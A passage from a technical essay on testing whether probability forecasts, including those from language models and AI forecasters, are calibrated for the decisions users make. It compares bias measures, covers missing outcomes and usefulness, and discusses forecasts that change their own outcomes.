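2. The forecasts come from a continuous range, so no two in the record are equal, and the user takes a different action every time.
3. A swap rule can therefore give each case its own replacement. The most profitable rule replaces each forecast with the outcome that followed it, and earns 1 every time.
4. The gain in each case is (p − y)². Since p is at least 1/3 away from both 0 and 1, the gain is at least 1/9.

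The forecaster therefore shows a loss of at least 1/9 on any record, however large. This user's apparent regret averages about 0.24, although the true regret is zero.

The argument also applies to any measure that, on every collection of cases, is at least as large as the swap regret of every best-responding user. The record is itself a collection of cases, so such a measure must be at least 1/9 on the record. It cannot shrink towards zero as a calibrated forecaster's record grows.

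A better method of calculation would not help either. Suppose every forecast is near 50% and its later decimals contain a code that determines the outcome. Anyone who knew the code could do far better than a user who took the forecasts at face value. But if no forecast ever repeats, the record looks exactly like a series of fair coin tosses. The forecaster who says 50.01% on dry days and 49.99% on wet ones uses the simplest such code, which can be detected only because the two numbers keep recurring. *A Ranking Approach for Measuring Calibration* (Chatterjee and Barber, 2026) gives a precise version of this limit for the reliability term of the Brier score. If forecasts can take any value in a range around 0.5, then for every method of estimation there are cases in which the average estimate is wrong by about 1/8 or more, however long the record.

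The difficulty goes away if forecasts repeat often enough. If a chatbot gives only multiples of 5%, there are 21 values to check, and about 16,000 cases spread evenly among them would be enough to detect a bias of 0.05 at any one value.

### Limiting the rules that count

One way round the conflict is to ignore gains that no sensible person would pursue. Rossellini and colleagues point out that nobody would take an umbrella only when the chance of rain is between 20% and 50%. They define cutoff calibration error as the largest value, over all unbroken ranges of forecasts, of

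| average over all cases of (y − p), counting cases outside the range as 0 |

The cutoff error in the frost record is 0.03, because the nights with a forecast of 0.3 had 30 more frosts than predicted, out of 1,000 nights overall. A user with two actions can gain at most twice the cutoff error by switching to another monotone rule, meaning one under which a higher forecast never makes the user less inclined to act. For the growers that limit is 0.06 a night, and the second grower could have gained 0.015.

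Rossellini and colleagues prove that the estimate from n cases is accurate to within (20 + √(2 ln(1/δ)))/√n with probability 1 − δ. For 10,000 cases and 95% confidence, this bound is 0.22, which is too loose to be useful. The estimate is much more accurate than the bound guarantees. In a long record, a perfectly calibrated forecaster's estimated error would exceed 1.25/√n at most about 5% of the time, and for 10,000 cases that threshold is 0.0125. An evaluator can get a more exact figure by repeatedly drawing random outcomes with the stated probabilities and recalculating the error.

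The cutoff measure is weaker for users with many actions. Suppose forecasts are spread evenly over the whole percentages from 20% to 80%, with each even percentage 0.1 too low and each odd one 0.1 too high. The errors cancel over any wide range, so the cutoff error is below 0.002. But the user in the proof, who names a different number for each forecast, loses 0.01 per case.

Gopalan, Stavropoulos and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Calibration for Decision Making*, show that how many alternative rules an evaluator can allow before testing becomes impossible depends on the rules' VC dimension. Here, that is the largest number of forecast values that the rules can divide between acting and not acting in every possible way. If the dimension is d, about d/ε² cases (ignoring logarithmic factors) are enough to estimate the loss to within ε, and at least about √d are necessary. Rules that act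 above a single threshold have dimension 1. Rules that act within up to r separate ranges have dimension 2r, so allowing even the odd umbrella rule would add few cases to the test.

Allowing every gradual correction of the forecasts, however, makes testing impossible. A correction that never changes faster than the forecast itself can still move slightly above and below 50%, and a user with a threshold of 50% changes action at each crossing. Such corrections can divide any finite set of forecasts in any way, so the VC dimension is infinite.

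To repair forecasts that fail a test against monotone rules, one can sort them and merge neighbouring groups until the event rate never falls as the forecast rises. Gopalan and colleagues prove that, with enough data, this single correction is nearly as good for every user as the best monotone correction for that user. Rossellini and colleagues show that Platt scaling, a popular alternative that fits an S-shaped curve, can leave forecasts miscalibrated even with unlimited data.

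### Rounding the forecasts

Bairaktari and colleagues object that any restricted list of rules is somewhat arbitrary, since an evaluator can't easily verify what kinds of error a forecaster makes. They prefer to change how people use the forecasts. If users round each forecast before responding to it, many cases lead to the same action, and an evaluator with hindsight can no longer choose a separate replacement action for each case.

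The familiar binned error works this way. Choosing the number of bins involves the same tradeoff as choosing a grid for sequential forecasts, so the best number for T cases is again about T^(1/3), or 20 for 8,000 cases. The error then shrinks roughly in proportion to T^(−1/3).

Their own soft-binned measure does better by choosing the grid to suit the forecaster:

1. For a grid with m equal steps, round each forecast at random to the grid point just below or just above, with probabilities that keep the average unchanged. With quarters, a forecast of 0.3 becomes 0.25 with probability 0.8 and 0.5 with probability 0.2.
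2. For each i from 0 to m, calculate the sum below, and keep the largest.
3. Repeat for m = 2, 4, 8 and so on. For each grid, take the larger of this sum and the step size 1/m. The measure is the smallest of the results.

The sum in the second step is

Σ πⱼ max(qⱼ − (i+1)/m, 0) for j ≤ i, plus Σ πⱼ max(i/m − qⱼ, 0) for j > i

where πⱼ is the share of cases at grid point j/m and qⱼ is their event rate. It is roughly the loss to a user whose threshold lies between i/m and (i+1)/m, leaving out biases so small that the rounding might have caused them. For the frost record, the finer grids give these values:

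| Steps m | Step size | Largest sum | Larger of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 0.063 | 0.011 | 0.063 |
| 32 | 0.031 | 0.019 | 0.031 |
| 64 | 0.016 | 0.023 | 0.023 |
| 128 | 0.008 | 0.026 | 0.026 |

The measure is therefore 0.023, from the grid with 64 steps. Any user with payoffs between 0 and 1 who rounds forecasts to that grid in the same way and then best responds has swap regret of at most 2 × 0.023 + 2/64, or about 0.08, regardless of the number of actions.

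The next table compares the measures, including smooth calibration error, which weights biases by an amount that can change only gradually with the forecast. Hartline and colleagues note that this error is almost zero for the forecaster who says 50.01% and 49.99%, so a small value does not protect a user with a threshold of 50%.

| Measure | Gains it limits | Estimation error after T cases |
|---|---|---|
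| Calibration decision loss | All | Does not shrink |
| Smooth calibration error | None | 1/√T |
| Square root of smooth calibration error | All, if users adapt their response | T^(−1/4) |
| Cutoff calibration error | Gains from monotone rules | 1/√T |
| Binned error | All, if users round | T^(−1/3) |
| Soft-binned measure | All, if users round | log T / √T |

The earlier point about fair coin tosses applies here too, so the error of any measure that limits every gain cannot shrink faster than 1/√T.

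Bairaktari and colleagues simulated events whose true probability was a mixture of a straight line and a U-shaped curve, and forecast them with a simple model that could not fit the curve. With equal parts of each, records of 1,000 cases gave a soft-binned error of 0.036 with a standard deviation of 0.006, compared with 0.068 and 0.016 for cutoff error. These figures overstate the advantage of the soft-binned measure, because its guarantee can multiply the error by four, while the guarantee for cutoff error only doubles it. After multiplying by these factors, the standard deviations are 0.024 and 0.032.

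They also checked how closely each measure followed the swap regret of a user with a threshold of 0.35. Cutoff, binned and soft-binned error all followed it well. They also tested reversed forecasts, replacing each p with 1 − p, though few real systems are likely to be wrong in this way. Cutoff error still bounded the regret but no longer correlated with it. Binned error stayed closely correlated and soft-binned error moderately so.

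Cutoff error seems the better choice when people mostly decide whether or not to act, since it requires no extra step from them. The soft-binned measure suits users with more options, but people who ask a chatbot for a probability will not round it to a prescribed grid, so the developer would have to round it before showing it to them.

Evaluators who report the reliability term of the Brier score can also estimate it with Chatterjee and Barber's method, which sorts the cases by forecast, multiplies the error y − p in each case by the error in the next, and averages the products. Chance errors in neighbouring cases are independent, so their products average out to zero, while a bias that neighbours share makes the average positive. On average, the estimate never exceeds the true reliability term, and it falls well short only if the bias changes abruptly between similar forecasts. The estimate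 is less informative about decisions, because with 10,000 cases even an estimate of zero is consistent with a reliability term of about 0.004 and so, by Hu and Wu's bound, with a calibration decision loss of up to about 0.13.

### Losses that are not linear in the outcome

Some losses depend on a quantity in a more complicated way. For example, each extra day a patient stays may cost a hospital little until the ward is full and much more afterwards, and the turning point differs between hospitals. A system can handle this by describing each outcome with a list of m features, chosen so that every user's loss is a weighted sum of them. The system would need infinitely many features to cover every possible turning point exactly.

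*Dimension-Free Decision Calibration for Nonlinear Loss Functions* proves that even checking decision calibration for exact best responders can then take at least about √m cases. The proof compares two situations, each with m equally common forecasts. In the first, a fresh coin toss in every case decides whether the outcome lands slightly above or below the forecast, so the forecasts are unbiased. In the second, one toss per forecast value fixes the direction for every case with that forecast. Some forecasts are then always too low and the rest always too high, and there is a user whose best responses separate exactly these two groups. An evaluator can tell the situations apart only when a forecast value repeats. As in the birthday problem, this takes about √m cases, or roughly 1,000 for a million features, and with infinitely many features it may never happen.

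The smooth version of the standard avoids the problem by assuming quantal-response users, who move gradually from one action to another and so cannot separate the forecasts that sharply. The number of cases the proof requires no longer depends on m, but it grows with the fourth power of η, the precision of the users. A user with |A| actions can also lose up to (ln|A| + 1)/η from the smoothing. With three actions and η = 10, that loss can reach 0.21 on a scale from 0 to 1. Reducing it to 0.021 would require η = 100, and therefore 10,000 times as many cases. The result proves that a test exists, but an evaluator with precise users and a record of ordinary size could not rely on its guarantee.

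### Outcomes that arrive late or never

Suppose a chatbot forecasts whether visas will arrive within 60 days. If a visa arrives on day 20, its forecast can be scored that day, but if it doesn't arrive in time, its forecast can't be scored until day 60. An evaluator who counts every resolved case will therefore include too many arrivals among recent forecasts. The arrival rate for each month's forecasts will start high and fall as they age. The evaluator can avoid this by leaving out a month's forecasts until all their deadlines have passed.

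Some outcomes never become known. If 100 of 1,000 cases stay unresolved and the event happened in 45% of the other 900, the overall rate could be anywhere from 40.5% to 50.5%. Collecting more data with the same share of unresolved cases would not narrow this range. If forecasts differ between resolved and unresolved cases, the event rates may differ too, but similar forecasts don't rule out a difference.

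Mansouri (2026), in *Hidden Tails*, addresses the problem by assuming a limit on how much the odds of the event can differ between hidden and observed cases that are otherwise alike. Mansouri studies the average of a forecaster's worst losses, but the same assumption works for average bias. If the odds differ by at most a factor of two, the event rate among the 100 hidden cases lies between 0.29 and 0.62, and the overall rate between 0.434 and 0.467. An evaluator cannot tell from the record which factor is right, and so should report results for several factors.

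It is better to track down some of the missing outcomes, starting with those that could change the result most relative to the cost of finding them. Mansouri tested this by hiding known loan repayments and then recovering about 16% of them. Choosing cases this way removed a median of 61% of the estimated uncertainty from the hidden outcomes, compared with 16% when choosing at random.

### Outcomes seen after only one action

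*Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (2026) describes the simplest case, in which a lender approves everyone whose score passes a threshold and learns the outcomes only for them. The evaluator can test the forecasts for the approved group as usual, but has nothing to compare with the forecasts for the refused group, because a refused loan cannot default. The gap is easy to see in this case because the records contain no outcomes at all for one of the two actions.

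Bias from missing outcomes is easier to miss when staff use their own judgment about whom to test. In the earlier example, the doctor scanned the 100 patients with a telling sign out of the 200 with a forecast of 0.3, and everyone's condition eventually became known. If only a scan reveals the disease, the evaluator sees 50 cases among the 100 scanned patients and concludes that the forecasts are 0.2 too low, although they are perfectly calibrated. *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels* (2026) notes that medical researchers have long studied this problem, which they call verification bias. An evaluator can look for this bias by checking whether patients with the same forecast are more likely to have a known outcome under some doctors than others.

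The most reliable remedy is to make random exceptions, such as approving some applicants whom the lender would normally refuse. This is expensive. If 30% of them would default, detecting a bias of 0.05 takes about 660 loans, of which about 200 would default. In medicine, random exceptions are often unacceptable. *Learning Under Treatment-Induced Label Indeterminacy with Expert Annotations of Counterfactual Outcomes* (2026) considers neurological patients whose treatment determined whether anyone could observe their recovery. For those without an observed outcome, it uses experts' estimates of what would have happened. These estimates may be the best available evidence, but testing the system against them compares its forecasts with experts' forecasts, not with outcomes.

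### Updates and changing populations

An updated model is a different forecaster, so the old record no longer shows how the current system performs. The distribution of forecasts often changes on the release date, before any new outcomes arrive, and the gaps may jump later. If the evaluator pools the versions, an old bias in the opposite direction can offset a new one and hide it. If 200 cases per action resolve each month, finding a bias of 0.05 takes about four months, so a developer who updates the model every three months will never finish testing a version. Running the new version on old questions is faster, but a language model may have learned the answers in training, so the evaluator should use only questions that were still open when the model's training data ended.

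The population can also change while the model stays the same. To see how, the evaluator should track how often forecasts fall in each range and the event rate within each range. If only the mix of forecasts changes, errors among forecasts that lead to the same action may stop cancelling, as in the frost example. If the event rates change, the forecasts need correcting, and a simple correction may not be enough. *Confidence Is Not a Promise* (2026) notes that temperature scaling, for example, works unevenly across the range of forecasts and under such shifts.

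Testing only recent cases reveals a change sooner but reduces the sample. With the latest 200 cases for an action and an event rate near 0.45, an evaluator has about an 80% chance of finding a bias of 0.1, but only a 30% chance of finding one of 0.05.

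## Reporting usefulness beside bias, and what real systems show

A forecaster who gives a 31% chance of frost every night would be perfectly calibrated on the frost record, where frost came on 310 of the 1,000 nights, and therefore decision calibrated for every user. But no user would gain anything from these forecasts. The grower with a threshold of 0.2 would cover the trees every night and the grower with a threshold of 0.55 never would, just as if they knew only how common frost is. Ranking forecasters on bias alone would put this one above the original, even though the original's forecasts separate safe nights from risky ones.

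Something close to this happens with real systems. Abbasli, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Claim-Level Confidence Calibration for Reliable Decision Making with Large Language Models*, compared eight ways of attaching a confidence to a language model's answers. For trivia answers from a small model, Llama 3.1 8B, Platt scaling gave the lowest expected calibration error, at 0.013. But its Brier score was 0.249, barely better than the 0.25 a forecaster gets by always stating 50%. Right answers had higher confidence than wrong ones only about half the time, as would be expected by chance. Although the confidences were nearly perfect by the usual measure, they would have given a user almost no help in deciding which answers to check.

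### The share of the possible saving

An evaluator therefore needs a measure of usefulness to report beside the bias. Meteorologists use relative economic value, which is the share of the saving available from perfect foresight that the forecasts deliver beyond the best fixed action:

value = (cost of best fixed action − cost with forecasts) / (cost of best fixed action − cost with perfect foresight)

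The grower with a threshold of 0.2 would pay 200 to cover the trees on all 1,000 nights and lose 310 by never covering them, so the best fixed action costs 200. With perfect foresight, the grower would cover them only on the 310 frosty nights and pay 62. Best responding to the forecasts costs 160, so their value is (200 − 160)/(200 − 62), or about 0.29. With the constant forecast of 0.31, the grower pays 200, so the value is 0.

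The same forecasts are worth different amounts to growers with other thresholds.

| Threshold | Best fixed action | With forecasts | Perfect foresight | Value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 50 | 50 | 15.5 | 0 |
| 0.2 | 200 | 160 | 62 | 0.29 |
| 0.35 | 310 | 265 | 108.5 | 0.22 |
| 0.45 | 310 | 295 | 139.5 | 0.09 |
| 0.55 | 310 | 325 | 170.5 | −0.11 |
| 0.7 | 310 | 310 | 217 | 0 |

The growers with thresholds of 0.35, 0.45 and 0.55 all cover their trees on the same 300 nights, so they face the same bias. Yet two of them gain from the forecasts, while the third would do better to ignore them. The growers at the two ends of the table gain nothing because every forecast falls on the same side of their threshold.

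Value and swap regret are connected. If a user replaced each action with the best substitute for it, the total cost would fall by the total swap regret. The new cost could not exceed that of the best fixed action, because using that action throughout is one of the permitted replacements. It follows that

value = value after the best replacements − total swap regret / total saving from perfect foresight

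where the first term on the right is never negative. Decision calibration removes the second term, so it guarantees that a user who follows the forecasts does at least as well as with any fixed action. It guarantees nothing more. For the grower with a threshold of 0.55, the first term is 0 and the second is 15/139.5. Even a perfect correction for bias would only raise this grower's value from −0.11 to 0, and any further gain would have to come from forecasts with better resolution.

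A report should give an interval for value as well as for bias. If the nights are independent, the 95% interval for the first grower's saving runs from about 28 to 52, which puts the value between roughly 0.20 and 0.38. Value is measured against perfect foresight, which nobody has, so a value of 0.29 might be poor for tomorrow's frost and excellent for frost two weeks away. The baseline matters too, because few users would otherwise take the same action every night. A grower who can already get a free forecast from the national weather service should replace the cost of the best fixed action with the cost of following that forecast.

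### Weather forecasts judged by their costs

Raeth and Ludwig, in *Forecast Skill Is Not Decision Skill*, applied this kind of analysis to two leading weather models: IFS ENS, the physics-based system of the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts, and ArchesWeatherGen, a machine-learning model trained on past weather. For each forecast in 2021, both models simulated 50 possible futures up to 15 days ahead. The probability of an outcome was the share of those futures in which it occurred.

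Raeth and Ludwig could not find any weather decisions with published cost functions, so they invented plausible ones for three kinds of user in Europe:

- A farmer decides whether to protect plants from frost. The plants die at some temperature between −4°C and 4°C, depending on the crop, and suffer partial damage up to 3 degrees above it.
- A public authority decides whether to take protective measures against heat, with the greatest harm starting somewhere between 30°C and 38°C.
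- A wind-farm operator promises one of ten levels of output or switches the turbines off, and pays a penalty for any shortfall.

They varied the temperatures and costs to represent many users, each of whom took the action with the lowest expected cost. They then recorded the observed cost and the "cost gap", the difference between expected and observed cost.

The two models performed similarly on the continuous ranked probability score, a standard proper score for forecasts of quantities. But they led to different losses, and which model was better depended on the user.

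| Task | Machine-learning model's cost gap | Its observed cost |
|---|---|---|
| Frost, 15 days ahead, hardy plants | Up to 19% smaller | Up to 15% lower |
| Frost, 15 days ahead, sensitive plants | Up to 15% larger | Up to 11% higher |
| Heat, 10 days ahead, high temperatures | Up to 18% smaller | Up to 9% lower |
| Wind power | Little difference | Slightly lower |

The ranking for heat also varied by region, with the machine-learning model doing better around the Mediterranean than in central Europe. Raeth and Ludwig suspect that the wind results differed little because the operator's choice depends on the whole range of wind speeds, much as the overall score does. A farmer with one critical temperature depends on forecasts in a small part of the range, where a model can be unusually good or bad without much effect on its average score.

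The cost gap is harder to interpret. Decision calibration compares average expected cost with average observed cost, but Raeth and Ludwig took the absolute difference for each forecast and then averaged those differences, because averages can hide poor individual forecasts. A perfectly calibrated forecaster does not get a gap of zero on this measure. Suppose the chance of frost is 30% every night, and a grower with a threshold of 0.55 leaves the trees uncovered. With a forecast of 0.3, the grower expects to lose 0.3 and loses either 0 or 1, so the gap averages 0.42. A forecast of 0 would lead to the same action and a smaller average gap of 0.3.

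The measure can therefore reward overconfidence. The machine-learning model's simulated futures for temperature tended to be too similar to one another, a sign of overconfidence, so its smaller cost gaps are not clear evidence that it was better calibrated for those users. The observed costs are better evidence because they form a proper score, and for frost and heat they favoured the same model as the cost gaps did. This evidence is still limited, because the percentages are the largest differences among many simulated users, and Raeth and Ludwig checked each model against a different reconstruction of the year's weather. Their results support choosing a weather model by its cost to the particular user, but leave open how biased either model was within each action.

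### Confidence stated by language models

Most measurements of language models concern the probability that an answer is right, not the probability of a future event. That probability matters to anyone deciding whether to accept an answer or check it. Zhao and colleagues proved that ordinary confidence calibration is enough for such a user, provided the user faces the same mix of questions as in the test.

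In *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026) asked 11 models to answer questions from six sets and state how likely their answers were to be right. Average confidence was 88% and average accuracy was 79%. The models were most overconfident on hard questions, such as logic puzzles from law-school entrance exams, and mostly underconfident on easy science and reading questions.

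Michael and colleagues created a test called LifeEval to vary difficulty without changing the subject. A model receives a person's sex and an age the person has already reached, guesses the age at death, and gives the probability that the guess is within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years of the truth. US life tables supply the correct probability. For the 1-year range, average confidence was 34.2% and the correct figure was 9.6%. For the 20-year range, they were 80.5% and 92.0%. Someone who asks only hard questions therefore faces a much larger bias than the overall gap of nine points.

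The five models trained to reason before answering had an average calibration error of 0.037 on LifeEval, compared with 0.150 for the other six. Newer models have since replaced all eleven, so the difference between the groups is more informative than the figures. The models also tended to give round numbers. Among the six not trained to reason, 91% of stated confidences were multiples of 5%. Rounding loses some detail but makes the forecasts easier to test.

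### Probabilities inside the model

Developers can also read a model's confidence directly from the probability it assigns to each possible next word. The training that follows a model's initial training on text can make these probabilities less well calibrated. *JEV versus LLMs* (2026) cites OpenAI's finding that GPT-4's calibration error on a set of exam questions rose from 0.007 to 0.074 during this later training.

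In *Balancing Classification and Calibration Performance in Decision-Making LLMs*, Yaldiz, Spiliopoulou and colleagues (2026) compared two ways of adapting a model to a task. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to reproduce the correct answer directly. In reinforcement learning, it writes out its reasoning and receives a reward if its final answer is right. They trained three sizes of the Qwen3 model on 500 examples each of commonsense questions and content moderation. The largest model's results on commonsense questions were typical.

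| Training | Accuracy | Expected calibration error |
|---|---|---|
| None beyond the original model | 80.5% | 0.168 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 81.3% | 0.060 |
| Reinforcement learning | 83.8% | 0.148 |

Reinforcement learning made the model more accurate but left it extremely overconfident. Yaldiz and colleagues attribute this to the model's written reasoning, which usually settles the answer before the model states it. The probability of the final answer then reflects how clearly the reasoning points to it, and indicates little about how often such reasoning is right. They changed the training to adjust that probability directly, which reduced the calibration error by up to nine points with about the same accuracy.

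Overconfidence this large can leave users worse off than if they ignored the model's confidences. Suppose a user loses 1 by relying on a wrong answer and 0.1 by checking an answer, which always reveals the right one. The user should check whenever the confidence is below 90%. If the model trained by reinforcement learning always gave a confidence above 90%, the user would never check and would lose 0.162 per question. The user would lose 0.1 per question by checking every answer, and 0.016 by checking only the wrong ones. The value of the confidences would therefore be about −0.74.

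These results do not necessarily contradict the good performance of reasoning models on LifeEval, because the two studies measured different numbers. Michael and colleagues asked the models to state a confidence, while Yaldiz and colleagues read the probability of the final word. An evaluator should test whichever number the user will see.

### Confidence expressed in prose

A chatbot may express its confidence in phrases such as "I am fairly sure" instead of numbers. Band, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Linguistic Calibration of Language Models*, proposed judging such text by the forecasts its readers make. The model writes a paragraph on a topic. A reader then gets a related question and uses the paragraph to assign probabilities to possible answers. The text is linguistically calibrated if these probabilities are calibrated.

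The researchers trained Llama 2 7B to write this way in two stages. First, they sampled many paragraphs from the model for each topic and had another model summarize them, with confidence statements based on how often each claim appeared. They trained the original model to imitate these summaries. Then they used reinforcement learning to reward paragraphs that led a simulated reader to assign a high probability to the correct answer. The reward was the logarithmic score, a proper scoring rule.

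Readers made much better calibrated forecasts from the trained model's text than from the text of a version trained only to be factually correct, and their answers were about as accurate. This held for both human and simulated readers, and the improvement extended to biographies, which were not part of the training. Band and colleagues also checked that the confidences covered a wide range, to make sure the model wasn't always expressing its average accuracy.

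The idea is close to decision calibration because it judges text by its effect on the people who use it. But the test measured ordinary calibration of the readers' most probable answers, and the readers made no decisions with consequences. They were also told to ignore what they already knew, so the result does not cover informed users, such as the doctor who noticed a telling sign.

### Whether a model's choices fit its probabilities

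The probability a language model states may not agree with the action it recommends. Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Act Like Rational Agents?*, tested this on four medical tasks: diagnosing heart disease and diabetes, and finding the causes of fever and of crying in children. They asked the model for the probability of a condition in one conversation, and in another asked it to decide whether to diagnose the condition, rule it out or defer.

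If the stated probability contains everything the model used to decide, the true diagnosis should not help predict the decision among cases with the same probability. All 16 combinations of model and task failed a statistical test of this condition. Knowing the true diagnosis improved predictions of DeepSeek R1's decisions on fever by 23%, but improved predictions of GPT-5's decisions on diabetes, made with extensive reasoning, by only 0.2%. The improvement was clearly above zero in 12 of the 16 combinations.

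The 200 patients in the earlier example showed the same pattern, but there the extra information came from a second observer, the doctor. Here, one model produced both the probability and the decision, so some information about the patient seems to have affected its decision but not its stated probability. Recalibrating the probabilities did not remove the effect. A user who asks such a model only for a probability may therefore miss information that its recommendation would reveal.

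This test measured consistency, not calibration. A model could pass with probabilities that were all far too high, as long as its decisions followed from them.

### Measuring the losses from language models

In *Task-Aware Calibration*, Tomov, Fuchsgruber and colleagues (2026) came closer to testing language models by the decisions they support. They sampled many answers to the same question and sorted them by meaning into a few options, such as ratings from 1 to 5, or answering and abstaining. They used each option's share of the samples as its probability, and the decision was which option to give as the final answer.

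Their task calibration error is the extra loss from choosing the best response to these probabilities instead of to corrected ones, which is Hu and Wu's measure applied to a single known task. Across the tasks they tried, it strongly predicted how much recalibration would improve the final answers, while expected calibration error was mostly uncorrelated with the improvement. This is good evidence for measuring the loss in the task at hand, although the losses came from standard benchmarks, not from what anyone actually stood to lose.

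Costs can also reverse the ranking of systems that businesses already use. In 2026, developers began offering typed decision models, which take a question and a list of options and return a probability for each option, so that software can act on the result. *TypedBench* (2026) tested several of them on assigning priorities to tickets. When giving a ticket too low a priority was the costlier mistake, acting on the probabilities of the two most accurate models cost more than taking their top answers. Acting on the weaker models' probabilities saved money, a difference that comparing accuracy alone would not have shown.

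A buyer also cannot rely on a single calibration result. According to *Confidence Is Not a Promise*, one study of Jev, a commercial typed decision model, found it well calibrated across 37 datasets, while another found it systematically underconfident on an artificial benchmark. *StartLux-Decision* (2026), which introduces a competing model, found Jev overconfident, with a calibration error of 13.8 percentage points. In a study of crash reports described in *Typed Decision Models* (2026), Jev's probabilities implied that 4.8% of cases had a particular feature, while people found it in 2.7%. These results can all be correct because calibration depends on the questions as well as the model.

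*Confidence Is Not a Promise* comes closest to an audit by action. It examines a common arrangement in which software accepts a model's answer if the model's confidence exceeds a threshold and otherwise passes the case to a person. The operator promises that a target share of the accepted answers, such as 95%, will be right. In 190 evaluations, choosing a threshold because it appeared to meet the target on past data missed the target 147 times. Learn then Test, which accepts a threshold only if a statistical test supports it, met the target every time.

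That success depended on new cases resembling the old ones. With a threshold set on English text, Jev met a 95% accuracy target in only 8 of 51 other language settings, and ordinary typing errors were enough to make it miss a target when the threshold was set on clean text. This is a strong reason for evaluators to test each language and kind of input separately. But the audit compares accuracy with a fixed target, and only for accepted answers, whereas decision calibration would compare accuracy with the average stated confidence, and would also do so for the cases passed to a person.

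### AI forecasters

AI systems built to forecast real events have improved quickly. *Can LLMs Predict the Future?* (2026) cites a 2025 study of 300 questions from the prediction market Kalshi, in which leading models were overconfident and most scored worse than a constant forecast of the base rate.

By late 2026, the best AI forecasters were about level with the best people. The main comparison is ForecastBench. Epoch AI explains that it uses questions whose answers are not yet known, so models cannot have learned them in training. Some questions come from prediction markets and others from databases, such as those of economic statistics. In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute compared the leading systems with superforecasters, people with exceptional forecasting records, in *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*. Good Judgment objected in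 *Not So Fast* that the human forecasts all dated from 2024, so the AI systems were competing against a fixed record.

A more recent contest avoids that objection. In *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, Wilson (2026) reports that ten professional forecasters on the platform Metaculus beat a team of the ten best bots by 0.26 points per question, a difference that chance could easily explain. In the second quarter of 2025, the gap had been 20 points. A team of all 274 bots trailed the professionals by 12 points, so the choice of bots still mattered. In *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, Alexander (2026) concludes that AI forecasters now equal or beat the best human forecasters on traditional questions.

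It is less clear whether these forecasters add anything to what users can already get. On ForecastBench's market questions, forecasters receive the current market price, which is a probability forecast. Dominus (2026) compared them with that price in August 2026. Among forecasters with enough resolved questions, 442 scored worse than the price, and none scored better after allowing for the many comparisons. Such forecasters may still be useful for questions with no market. But for someone who can see the price, most of them would have negative value on average, even if they easily beat the base rate.

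These contests rank forecasters by average scores, and the weather study shows that an average may reveal little about a particular user. *Benchmarking Forecasting Agents on Yesterday's Tomorrows* (2026) addresses part of the problem by reporting expected calibration error beside the Brier score. It points out that a system can score well by separating likely from unlikely events and still be overconfident, which is harmful when a user weighs the probability against costs. But expected calibration error does not show which users would lose, or how much.

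### Which studies tested decision calibration

Only the early experiments tested decision calibration as Zhao and colleagues defined it, or a close relative of it.

| What the study tested | Studies |
|---|---|
| Decision calibration or threshold calibration, with simulated users | Zhao and colleagues on skin lesions and ImageNet; Sahoo and colleagues on hospital stays and other quantities |
| Costs of decisions, or a related measure of miscalibration | Raeth and Ludwig; Tomov and colleagues; *TypedBench* |
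| Accuracy within one action | *Confidence Is Not a Promise* |
| Ordinary calibration only | Michael and colleagues; Yaldiz and colleagues; Band and colleagues; Abbasli and colleagues; *StartLux-Decision* |
| Consistency between probabilities and choices | Yamin and colleagues |

No developer or independent evaluator appears to have published an audit of a deployed AI system that reports the bias within each action, using real users' costs. Lack of data is probably not the reason, since forecasting benchmarks already store each forecast with its outcome. Their operators could choose a few thresholds, such as 5%, 20%, 50% and 80%, and publish the average bias on each side of each threshold. Beside these biases, they could report the forecasts' value to a user with that threshold, compared with the base rate and, where there is one, the market price.

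## When the forecast changes the outcome

The guarantees so far have assumed that a forecast doesn't affect the event it is about. A performative forecast changes the event's probability, usually through the action it prompts. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (Fybish and Susnjak, 2025) gives two examples from hospitals. A forecast that a discharged patient will probably be readmitted within weeks can lead staff to arrange follow-up care that prevents the readmission. A forecast that a patient will probably die can lead doctors to withdraw life-saving treatment, and the patient then dies. These self-defeating and self-fulfilling forecasts cause different problems for decision calibration, and simplified versions of the two examples show why.

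### Opposite forecasts that both come true

Suppose doctors withhold intensive care from patients whose forecast probability of death is 0.5 or more. The patients are alike, and 30% of them die with care and 90% without it. If a system forecasts 0.3 for everyone, the doctors give care and 30% die. If it forecasts 0.9 for everyone, the doctors withhold care and 90% die. Both sets of forecasts are calibrated. They are also decision calibrated, since each leads doctors to treat every patient the same way and matches the death rate that results. But the second system leads to 600 more deaths per 1,000 patients than the first.

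The record left by the forecasts of 0.9 does not reveal this, because it would show the same 900 deaths among 1,000 untreated patients if care were useless. *The self-fulfilling prophecy in medicine* distinguishes prophecies that change the outcome from those that change only how it comes about, and argues that both kinds stop doctors from learning. *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* describes how this could happen with ECMO, a scarce treatment in which a machine adds oxygen to the blood outside the body. If a hospital refuses ECMO to everyone whose forecast chance of survival is below 10%, and the technology then improves enough to save some of them, nobody will notice.

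Testing a rival system on the same record would make matters worse, because an evaluator would reject the system that could have saved 600 people. On the 1,000 untreated patients, the forecast of 0.9 has a Brier score of 0.09, while a forecast of 0.3 would have scored 0.45. Had the hospital used the rival system from the start, the rival would have had the better score, 0.21 against 0.57. *Performative Prediction* (Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2023) calls a model performatively stable if no alternative does better on the data that results from using that model, and compares this situation to an echo chamber.

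Swap regret misleads in the same way. The losses below are based on the assumptions that recovery is harder without intensive care and that a death in intensive care is worse than a death elsewhere. These losses would lead doctors to withhold care at a forecast of 0.5 or more.

| | Patient survives | Patient dies |
|---|---|---|
| Care | 0 | 1 |
| No care | 0.2 | 0.8 |

After forecasts of 0.9, the doctors' average loss is 0.74. Swap regret is calculated by changing the action while keeping the outcomes fixed, so it assumes that 90% of the patients would have died even with care, for a loss of 0.90. Since this is higher than 0.74, the doctors appear to have no regret. In fact, only 30% would have died with care, for a loss of 0.30. The guarantee of no swap regret therefore no longer means that the doctors chose the action that would cause the lowest loss.

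### A forecast that cannot come true

Now suppose officials intervene against a local outbreak of disease whenever the forecast probability that it will spread is 0.5 or more. Outbreaks spread 10% of the time if the officials intervene and 70% of the time if they don't. No forecaster who gives a single number per outbreak can be unbiased within each action:

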